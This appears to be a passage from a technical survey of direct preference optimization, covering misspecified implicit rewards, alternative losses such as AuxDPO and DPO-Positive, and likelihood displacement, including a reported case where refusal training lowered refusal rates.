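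Borso, Paglieri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Based Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models*, derive a related surrogate for models that generate through random jumps between discrete states in continuous time. It compares the rates at which the policy and the reference jump between states, along noised versions of the two outputs. The evidence for it is slight so far. They trained a model to write integers as rows of ones followed by zeros, then used comparisons to make it favour odd numbers. The share of odd numbers rose above 90%, while the share of well-formed sequences dipped and then recovered.

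### Likelihoods by type of model

The table covers models that define a distribution over outputs. An image–text similarity model only scores how well a picture fits a caption, so it has no such distribution and no likelihood to look up.

| Model | What replaces or supplies $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ | Exact? | What else can raise the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Sum of token log-probabilities | Yes | Small gains per token on a long preferred response |
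| Language model with length averaging (SimPO) | Mean token log-probability, without a reference | Computed exactly, but not the log-probability of a response | Gains on many routine tokens, which can outweigh one decisive error |
| Gaussian action policy | Negative squared error of actions, summed with a discount | Yes | Predictions far from rejected actions; a narrower Gaussian, if the variance is trainable |
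| Diffusion image model (Diffusion-DPO) | Reduction in noise-prediction error relative to the reference | No; derived from a bound that a later approximation breaks | Worse denoising of rejected images |
| Flow model (Flow-DPO) | Reduction in velocity error relative to the reference | No; the exact value requires solving a differential equation | Worse predictions on rejected images, especially at high noise |
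| Masked diffusion language model | Sampled estimate of a lower bound | No; noisy, and biased once inside the loss | Length; a looser bound on rejected responses |
| Discrete diffusion model with jump rates | Comparison of jump rates with the reference | No; derived from a path-level surrogate | Lower jump rates toward rejected outputs, whether or not their probability falls |

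## What is learned when the policy cannot represent the raters' reward

The DPO derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution, which is false for a real network even when it supplies an exact likelihood. The network's implicit rewards cover only some reward functions. If the reward behind the raters' choices isn't among them, DPO is misspecified, and no amount of data will make the model reproduce those choices. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what training produces instead and show that the trained policy can be worse than the starting model.

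### DPO estimates the closest reward in a restricted family

Let $n(x,y,y')$ be the number of times raters compare $y$ with $y'$, $p^*$ the true chance that they prefer $y$, and $p_\theta$ the chance that the policy's implicit reward implies. The expected DPO loss on a pair is the KL divergence between $p^*$ and $p_\theta$, plus a term that depends only on the raters. Training therefore minimizes

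$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta\big).$$

Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a projection. A reward function assigns one number to each response to each prompt, so it is a point in a space with very many dimensions. The implicit rewards of a network with $d$ parameters form a surface of at most $d$ dimensions in that space. DPO picks the point on the surface closest to the raters' reward, where closeness depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

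If the policy can represent the raters' reward, it can fit every pair exactly, so the number of comparisons per pair doesn't affect what is learned, provided the comparisons link all the responses. If it can't, it must get some pairs wrong, and those numbers determine which. Adding more comparisons of one kind of pair can then change what the model learns, even if raters' tastes stay the same.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves the same result for any scores trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, without assuming that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. So the separate reward model in RLHF can be misspecified too, but developers can give it any architecture, while DPO's rewards have to come from the policy.

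### A three-response example

The smallest counterexample from Gopalan and colleagues has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$, so all three are equally likely. Any change that makes A more likely relative to C makes B less likely relative to C.

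Each kind of comparison calls for a different value of $\theta$:

- A beats C by 1, which requires $\beta\theta = 1$.
- B beats C by 2, which requires $\beta\theta = -2$.
- B beats A by 1, which requires $\beta\theta = -\tfrac12$.

If nearly all the data compare A with C, DPO sets $\beta\theta$ close to 1. The policy then favours A over B, although raters prefer B. The table shows the exact solutions for $\beta = 1$:

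| Comparisons in the data | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Equal numbers of all three pairs | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| Ten A–C pairs for each A–B and each B–C pair | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| A–C pairs only | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| RLHF with the true reward, same policy family | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

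When A–B and B–C pairs are equally common and A–C pairs outnumber each of them by more than about 3.65 to 1, training shifts probability from the best response to the second best, and the average reward falls below that of the reference policy. This is worse than likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response can lose probability but still becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

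RLHF with an accurate reward can't score below 2.00. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so another policy can only beat it on reward minus penalty if its reward is higher.

None of the usual explanations for failure applies here, because the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the data are unlimited, the optimizer finds the true minimum, and the reference policy gives every response a reasonable probability. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the failure occurs for large $\beta$, where they can treat the surface of implicit rewards as flat. In this example the margins are exactly proportional to $\theta$, so the reversal happens at any $\beta$.

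The example proves that clean data and perfect optimization are not enough, but it gives little evidence of how often the problem occurs in real models or how large it is. The example ties A and B together by construction, whereas a language model has billions of parameters it can use to separate two responses.

### AuxDPO adds an offset to each response

Gopalan and colleagues base their fix on how RLHF behaves when the policy can change only slightly. In the three-response example, small changes in $\theta$ shift probability between A and B, so RLHF responds only to the difference between their rewards, and adding 1.5 to both has no effect.

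After subtracting 1 from every reward, which has no effect on preferences, the raters' reward for A, B and C is $(1, 2, 0)$. It splits into two parts:

$$(1,\,2,\,0) = (-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12,\,0) + (\tfrac32,\,\tfrac32,\,0).$$

The policy can represent the first part, and the second has no effect on RLHF. The new method, AuxDPO, gives every response a trainable offset $\delta$, which it adds to the implicit reward. A constraint limits the offsets to directions that RLHF ignores:

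$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] = 0.$$

In the example, AuxDPO fits all three comparisons exactly at $\beta\theta = -\tfrac12$, regardless of how often each appears. Developers discard the offsets after training.

AuxDPO is guaranteed to match RLHF only for large $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, AuxDPO moves $\theta$ to −0.5 and RLHF moves it to about −1.0, so AuxDPO goes in the right direction but only about half as far. DPO's original default was $\beta = 0.1$, so the guarantee does not cover typical training runs.

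AuxDPO's implementation also differs from its theory. With $n$ pairs there are $2n$ offsets, and full fine-tuning trains far more parameters than that. The gradients of different responses are then probably linearly independent, and if they are, the constraint holds exactly only when every offset is zero. The implementation relaxes the constraint to a penalty within each batch and forces the offsets to be nonzero. It is therefore unclear how much of AuxDPO's performance the geometric argument explains.

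Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons of how often a model gives the better response a higher probability. They also tested generated answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% before fine-tuning. After training on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of AI-rated responses, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also did much better than DPO when they trained only a small part of the network, as the theory predicts.

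### Some preferences fit no score at all

A larger network can help with the problem above, but not if the raters' choices don't follow any reward function. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* analyses this case. It can arise when raters disagree, even if their preferences contain no cycle.

Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 70% of the time. These preferences give a consistent ranking, but they don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Log-odds add in that model, so if A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C 84% of the time. Even an unrestricted policy, trained on equal numbers of each pair, would settle on 64% for A over B and for B over C, and 76% for A over C.

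The paper measures this inconsistency with a quantity called triangle-curl. Let $f(y,y')$ be the log-odds that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$. For three responses, the curl is

$$f(y_1,y_2) + f(y_2,y_3) + f(y_3,y_1).$$

It is zero for every triple exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. In the example it is $0.85 + 0.85 - 0.85 = 0.85$. Writing $\mathcal{I}$ for the average squared curl over random triples, the paper shows that the lowest loss DPO can reach exceeds that of the best possible predictor by at most

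$$\tfrac18\,(\text{squared error in approximating the best-fitting score differences}) + \tfrac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, but the second doesn't. If all preference probabilities and predictions stay away from 0 and 1, the excess loss also has a lower bound proportional to $\mathcal{I}$. A dataset with only two responses per prompt can't be used to measure this bound or to check whether raters violate the condition, because it contains no triangles.

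The paper also makes precise what a low DPO loss implies about the policy. DPO counts a pair as correct when training has made the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference policy. Suppose the reference gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.10, and training changes these to 0.03 and 0.09. The preferred response now has the higher policy-to-reference ratio, 3 against 0.9, so the margin is positive and DPO counts the pair as correct, but the model is still three times as likely to produce the rejected response.

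Anyone reporting preference accuracy should therefore say which quantities they compared. The twelve comparisons of AuxDPO and DPO used raw probabilities, which the DPO loss does not directly order. Loss is also a rough guide to accuracy of either kind. The paper's bound allows a predictor whose loss is 0.02 above the minimum to be 20 percentage points less accurate than the best possible.

### What the comparison data determine

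Pukdee and colleagues identify a way of collecting data that guarantees a Bradley–Terry reward. For each prompt, draw the preferred response from one distribution $p_+$ and the rejected response independently from another, $p_-$. Given two texts $y$ and $y'$, the odds that $y$ was the preferred one are

$$\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y')\,p_-(y)},$$

so the reward is $\log(p_+/p_-)$. In the other direction, any preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model could have come from such a process.

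This is a better way to interpret data like Olmo 3's, where the larger of two Qwen models wrote every preferred response. Either model might have written either text, so the choice is still probabilistic given only the two texts. If the two models sampled independently, then with unlimited data the learned reward would be the log-ratio of their probabilities, which is finite for any text both models could write. In a real dataset most texts appear only once, so the network has to generalize from other pairs. Pairs made by editing a bad response into a good one violate the independence condition, and Pukdee and colleagues suggest being suspicious of the Bradley–Terry model for such pairs.

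They also trained scores on two synthetic datasets with the same best-fitting reward, only one of which followed the Bradley–Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, the scores learned from each dataset came close to that reward, but the average error in predicted preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points on the Bradley–Terry data and 6.6 on the other. More data makes the estimate more precise, but does not necessarily make it predict the raters' preferences more accurately.

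The size of the true reward gaps and the connectivity of the data both affect how quickly training finds the right order. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs determine scores on test responses. For any two score functions in the family, we can divide their squared disagreement on the compared pairs by the variance of their difference on test responses. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all such pairs of functions. If it is zero, two score functions can agree on all the training pairs and still differ on test responses.

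Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. The models trained on two safety-focused datasets, which had large learned margins but poor connectivity, reached accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. The model trained on SHP, which had smaller margins but the best connectivity, reached 78.4%. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own training pairs, which combined the largest margins with good connectivity, reached 82.2%.

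Connectivity does not detect a misspecified policy, though. In the three-response example with only A–C pairs, connectivity is zero if the scores can take any values, because nothing in the data constrains B. In the one-parameter family, comparing A with C fixes $\theta$, which fixes B, so connectivity is 1.5 even though the resulting answer is wrong.

### When the log-ratio is the right score

So far the log-ratio $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ has looked like a restriction inherited from RLHF. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derive it without RLHF. They assume that preferred responses come from the reference policy, which is roughly true when developers have already fine-tuned it on those responses, and that rejected ones come from another policy $\pi_l$. The "differential information" between two policies is the ratio of their probabilities, normalized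 to sum to one. The key condition relates two such ratios:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_l(y)} \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy that training should reach. Since the reward in such data is $\log(p_+/p_-) = \log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_l)$, the condition makes it equal to $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant. Won and colleagues prove that the log-ratio is then the only score, up to a constant, with which preference training recovers $\pi^*$.

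The condition can be rearranged to show where rejected responses should come from:

$$\pi_l(y) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}.$$

Suppose the reference gives two responses probability 0.5 each and the target gives them 0.8 and 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, their proportions among rejected responses should be reversed, 0.2 and 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the proportions should be 0.47 and 0.53, close to the reference. At small $\beta$, pairs with a strong contrast therefore imply a much more extreme target than developers may intend.

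This result is a limited defence of DPO. The condition nearly assumes the conclusion, and checking it requires knowing $\pi^*$. The theorem also lets the policy be any distribution, so it doesn't answer the objection from misspecification. In a synthetic test that met the condition, DPO came closer to the target than four other objectives. On two real datasets, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored higher under a reward model when trained with the log-ratio than with $\beta\log\pi_\theta$ alone. Won and colleagues take this as evidence that real preferences encode differential information. But the reference term also offsets some of the effect of response length, which could explain the higher scores.

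Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, start from what the optimal unrestricted policy does to each pair:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\times\left(\frac{P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{P(y_l\succ y_w\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

These ratios together determine the policy, so DPO can be seen as a way of estimating them. The exponent $1/\beta$ can turn a moderate preference into a very large ratio. If 75% of raters prefer one of two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, the odds are 3 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy makes that response $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, times as likely as the other.

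Bregman preference optimization, their method, replaces DPO's logistic loss with a family of losses from the literature on ratio estimation. Let $R = e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the usual margin. For any strictly convex, smooth function $h$, the loss is

$$h'(R)\,R - h(R) - h'(1/R).$$

One choice of $h$ gives DPO. All choices lead to the same optimal policy if the policy class has enough capacity. When capacity is limited, the optimal policies generally differ because each choice weights errors differently, and Kim and colleagues cite this as a reason to consider alternatives to DPO.

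Their preferred version, scaled Basu's power divergence, has a parameter $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a pair has weight 0.5 at margin 0, as in DPO, but 0.69 at margin 2, where DPO's weight is only 0.12. It therefore gives the most weight to pairs that are far from a tie, including those the model already ranks correctly. On Anthropic's dialogue data, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with this loss beat the dataset's preferred responses 57.0% of the time, compared with 48.5% for DPO, and its outputs were more varied. Adding the loss to SimPO raised a Llama 3 8B model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 55.9%.

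The method does not fix the failure in the three-response example. When training starts, every pair has $R = 1$, so all pairs have the same weight for any choice of $h$. If A–C pairs dominate, the first step goes in the same wrong direction as with DPO.

### Dropping the connection to RLHF

Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that early stopping, weight decay and dropout restrict a policy, as limited capacity does, and that DPO depends on these techniques. Many datasets contain a single label for each pair, so the loss is lowest at an infinite margin. An unrestricted policy that reached this minimum would ignore the reference, whatever the value of $\beta$.

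In practice, the limits on training are often what keep the policy near its reference. Under such limits, DPO and RLHF can have different solutions, even if RLHF has the true reward. In a small test, Hu and colleagues added the same penalty on the policy to both methods. The two solutions matched without the penalty and moved apart as it grew.

Hu and colleagues also re-derive the DPO loss from a Gaussian estimation model that has nothing to do with RLHF. The Gaussian here is an assumption about preference data, whereas in robot and image models it describes the outputs. Hu and colleagues do not believe the assumption, since choices between two responses are plainly not Gaussian. They argue that a loss can have several derivations, some of them absurd, so a derivation alone is weak evidence that the loss will work, and that how the loss behaves under the restrictions of actual training matters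 more.

Hu and colleagues also object that DPO makes good policies worse. Suppose the ideal policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in proportion to raters' preferences, and the reference already matches it. With $\beta = 1$, DPO would change these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it would put all the probability on the first response. They prove that a broad class of losses based on policy-to-reference ratios can't improve a policy on prompts where it is poor without damaging it where it is ideal.

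RLHF with the same reward would make the same change, because it is designed to raise the average reward, not to match the variety of raters' tastes. The change may suit a developer who wants the single best answer, but it should not satisfy one who wants outputs to reflect a range of preferences.

For the second kind of developer, Hu and colleagues propose a loss with two separate terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

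The first term is the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$ and no reference policy. The second is a KL penalty on drift from the reference, computed using responses sampled from the reference. If the reference is already ideal, both terms are at their minimum and the policy does not change. With one label per pair, the penalty also keeps the margin finite, because it would become infinite if a rejected response's probability fell to zero. In a test with the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 preferences and almost no regularization, this loss came close to those probabilities, while DPO converged on the first response alone.

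*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to any ideal policy that gives every response nonzero probability, however "ideal" is defined. It proposes several losses whose regularization is explicit rather than derived from an implicit reward, and reports higher win rates than DPO-based methods on real preference data.

Separating the terms does not solve misspecification, however. In the three-response example the reference policy is uniform, so the first term of the 2024 loss is identical to the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$. If the data contain only A–C pairs, that term still pushes the policy towards A and away from B, and the KL penalty can only reduce the shift. Collecting more comparisons that involve B would help, as would using a policy that can raise A's probability without lowering B's.

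## Where probability moves when a preferred response is pushed up

A language model uses the same parameters to compute the probability of every response, so a training step on one pair also changes the probability of responses that nobody compared. The step can also lower the probability of the preferred response itself, as in the earlier example where it fell from 0.10 to 0.08.

### The kernel inside a training step

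Let $g(y) = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the direction in parameter space that raises a response's log-probability fastest. One step of gradient descent on a pair, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = C\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)], \qquad C = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-m).$$

If the step is small, the log-probability of any response $z$ changes by about the inner product of $g(z)$ and $\Delta\theta$:

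$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(z) \approx C\,[K(z,y_w)-K(z,y_l)], \qquad K(u,v)=\langle g(u),g(v)\rangle.$$

The kernel $K$ is large when the parameter changes that make $u$ more likely also make $v$ more likely. A response gains probability if it is more similar to the preferred response than to the rejected one by this measure, and the same formula covers responses to other prompts. The kernel results from the network's architecture and everything the model has learned so far, rather than from a deliberate choice, and it keeps changing during training.

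Probabilities must add up to one, so the average of $g(z)$ over the policy's own responses is zero. The average of these first-order changes is therefore also zero, which means that if some responses gain probability, others must lose it.

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tracked such side effects in models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. During supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses, rephrasings of those responses, the rejected responses and even unrelated English sentences all became more likely at first. Scrambled versions of the preferred responses became less likely from the start. The preferred answers to *other* training questions kept gaining probability, which may explain why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with material from another. Ren and Sutherland also found that the models treated all responses written by ChatGPT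 as similar, whatever they meant. So the kernel can group responses by style even when raters compared them on content.

### Gradient entanglement

Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two compared responses. Putting each response in place of $z$ gives

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big).$$

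Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this dependence of each response on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement". The preferred response loses probability when

$$\langle g_w,g_l\rangle > \|g_w\|^2.$$

If $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, this condition is the same as $\rho\,\|g_l\| > \|g_w\|$. It therefore requires the gradients to overlap and the rejected response to have the longer one. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response's gradient was longer in practice. If the preferred response has a much longer gradient, both responses can become more likely. In either case, the gap between their log-probabilities grows by about $C\|g_w-g_l\|^2$.

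For example, suppose $\|g_w\| = 1$, $\|g_l\| = 2$ and $\rho = 0.6$, so the inner product is 1.2. The preferred response's log-probability changes by $-0.2C$ and the rejected response's by $-2.8C$. The loss decreases because the rejected response's log-probability falls faster.

Much of the overlap comes from words that the two responses share. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to prefer answers like "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" over the same answer starting with "Negative". The gradients for the two answers point in different directions at the first word. Training then makes the remaining words more likely after "Positive" and less likely after "Negative", but the model treats these two contexts as nearly the same. The preferred answer gained probability when the answers were one word long but lost it when they ended in the same words, and the loss was larger when the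 shared ending was longer.

However, the inequality did not hold in the runs with shared endings. The first-order formula predicted that the preferred answer would become more likely, but it became less likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation was too loose. The experiment supports the claim that more overlap means more displacement, but the inequality can't reliably predict the direction of change for a particular pair.

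### Displacement with one prompt and one token

Yuan and colleagues also proved that DPO works as intended on one-token answers if training changes only the model's last layer and the model spreads its probability evenly over some set of tokens. *Unintentional Unalignment*, by Razin, Malladi and colleagues, reports experiments in which DPO failed badly on one-token answers under ordinary training.

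Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
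|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space; variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

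Displacement does not require limited model capacity, long responses, a large dataset or a supervised stage before DPO, although earlier work attributed it to these factors. The dataset here was one pair of single-token responses, and Razin and colleagues found similar results when they skipped the supervised stage or replaced DPO with the related loss IPO.

Their explanation starts from the inner product that scores each next token. The vector for the context, $h$, is called the hidden embedding, and the vector for token $z$, $W_z$, is its unembedding. Their inner product is the token's logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, which changes the logit of every token $z$ in proportion to

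$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle.$$

If the preferred and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings, most of what they share cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining direction may have little to do with the meaning of the preferred token.

To see how this can favour "Yes", suppose that three unembeddings differ only along one axis, from denial to affirmation, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. "No" minus "Never" is then +1, a step towards affirmation. A step of size 1 with the unembeddings held fixed has this effect:

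| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | +1 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

"No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the DPO loss has fallen. In a real model, training also changes the unembeddings, which pushes the probability of "No" back up. Whether "No" ends up more or less likely than it started depends on which effect is stronger.

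### Finding the responsible pairs with CHES

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter as well. The part of the kernel that comes from the unembeddings is a weighted sum of inner products between the hidden embeddings of one response and those of the other. The weights lie between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that they were mostly positive in real models and set them all to 1. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the two responses, this gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

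$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, with sums of hidden embeddings in place of gradients. It takes much less compute to evaluate, since one forward pass over the dataset is enough.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a dataset by CHES and trained on five separate subsets of 512 pairs, from the lowest-scoring to the highest. On UltraFeedback, displacement rose with each step up in CHES score. Preferred responses gained probability in the lowest-scoring subsets and lost a great deal in the highest. Neither edit distance, which had been suggested earlier, nor the similarity of the last hidden embeddings alone predicted displacement.

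CHES is sensitive to response length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so a long rejected response tends to raise the score by adding more terms. Filtering by raw CHES would therefore favour pairs with long preferred responses, so Razin and colleagues filtered with a length-normalized version.

### Training a model to refuse can make it comply

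The most worrying result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests to refuse more of them. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals.

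DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal rates fell similarly on test prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the usual tradeoff between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop. The result resembles the experiment with "No" and "Never", in which training a model to prefer one denial to another made agreement more likely.

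Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the fall in refusal rates. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Filtering therefore requires discarding at least 85% of the pairs, which is a drawback when data are scarce.

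Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have high scores, and training on either kind alone lowered refusal rates. DPO on a separate set of responses, written by various models and labelled by people, caused no displacement. Whether each pair contrasts a refusal with an answer seems to matter more here than the number of pairs.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland found that nearly every response they tracked became less likely during DPO, including the preferred responses, the rejected ones and rephrasings of both. The lost probability must have moved to other responses, and they traced this shift to training that pushes down tokens that are already unlikely.

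Suppose that in some context token $j$ has probability $\pi_j$, and training takes a step of size $\eta$ on the logits to lower the rejected token's probability $\pi_l$. The step raises the logit of every other token $i$ by $\eta\pi_i$, so the likeliest tokens get the largest boost. After normalization, the first-order change is

$$\Delta\log\pi_i \approx \eta\Big(\pi_i + \pi_l - \sum_j\pi_j^2\Big).$$

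Any other token, including one from the preferred response, therefore loses probability when

$$\pi_i < \sum_j\pi_j^2 - \pi_l.$$

When one token dominates, the sum is close to 1, so almost every token is below the threshold. A small $\pi_l$ also keeps the threshold high. The most likely token other than the rejected one always gains.

For instance, suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a step with $\eta = 1$ pushes down the last. The new probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The most likely token gains about 0.10, and more than 0.09 of that comes from the two middle tokens, since the rejected token started with only 0.01.

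DPO pushes the preferred response up while pushing the rejected one down. Where the two responses first differ, they share a context, so the two pushes cancel on the logits of all other tokens. After that point the contexts differ, and each rejected token gets a downward push with no matching upward one. Single-token responses have no later tokens, so displacement in the single-token experiments must have a cause other than this unmatched push. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* nevertheless treats "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as two names for one phenomenon.

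DPO's weighting does little to prevent squeezing because it depends on the margin, not on how unlikely the rejected response is. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same effect in vision-language models when the rejected response is an "easy negative", whose loss is small but whose gradient is still large and noisy.

To find where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland fed the model each preferred response and recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token at every position. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO. By comparison, the log-probability of the preferred responses rose from −130 to −90 during supervised fine-tuning. This concentration of probability on the most likely tokens could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training, and it may contribute to vocabulary collapse.

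Their counterintuitive remedy was to fine-tune the model on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that DPO would no longer be pushing down unlikely text. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against the standard one before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as judge, it won 47% and 60%. Training on rejected responses may be reasonable when both responses are decent answers, but it would be strange with harmful ones.

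Ren and Sutherland also argue that squeezing helps explain why DPO tends to work better on responses sampled from the current policy, since those rarely have very low probability. But displacement was severe in the refusal experiment, even though it used the model's own responses. Sampling from the policy helps with squeezing but not necessarily with entanglement, because likely responses can still be too similar to each other.

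### Changing the balance between the two responses

DPO pushes the preferred response up and the rejected response down with equal strength. Yuan and colleagues consider a more general step, proportional to $d_w g_w - d_l g_l$, in which the two strengths can differ. The preferred response then loses probability when

$$\langle g_w,g_l\rangle > \frac{d_w}{d_l}\,\|g_w\|^2.$$

Raising $d_w/d_l$ protects the preferred response. If the ratio is too high and the gradients overlap, the rejected response becomes more likely too.

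**DPO-Positive**, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the balance only when the preferred response falls below its reference probability. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(m - \lambda\max\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right).$$

When the preferred response is below its reference probability, $d_w/d_l$ is $1 + \lambda/\beta$. Above it, the loss is ordinary DPO. With $\lambda = 5$, the fall from 0.10 to 0.08 would raise the loss from 0.693 to 0.927. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on Reddit summaries, preferred responses consistently gained probability under DPO-Positive, while both responses tended to lose probability under DPO. DPO-Positive needs no extra forward passes because it uses the same four log-probabilities as DPO, but it adds a setting to tune and makes the rejected response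 more likely to gain probability.

**DPO-Shift** (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead reduces the push on the rejected response by multiplying its implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below 1, so that $d_w/d_l = 1/f$. Compared with a DPO step, this changes the preferred response's log-probability by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$, which is a gain whenever the two gradients have a positive inner product, as they did for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. However, the margin increases less for most pairs. The method also loses DPO's connection to RLHF, because $\beta\log Z(x)$ no longer cancels when the two rewards have different multipliers.

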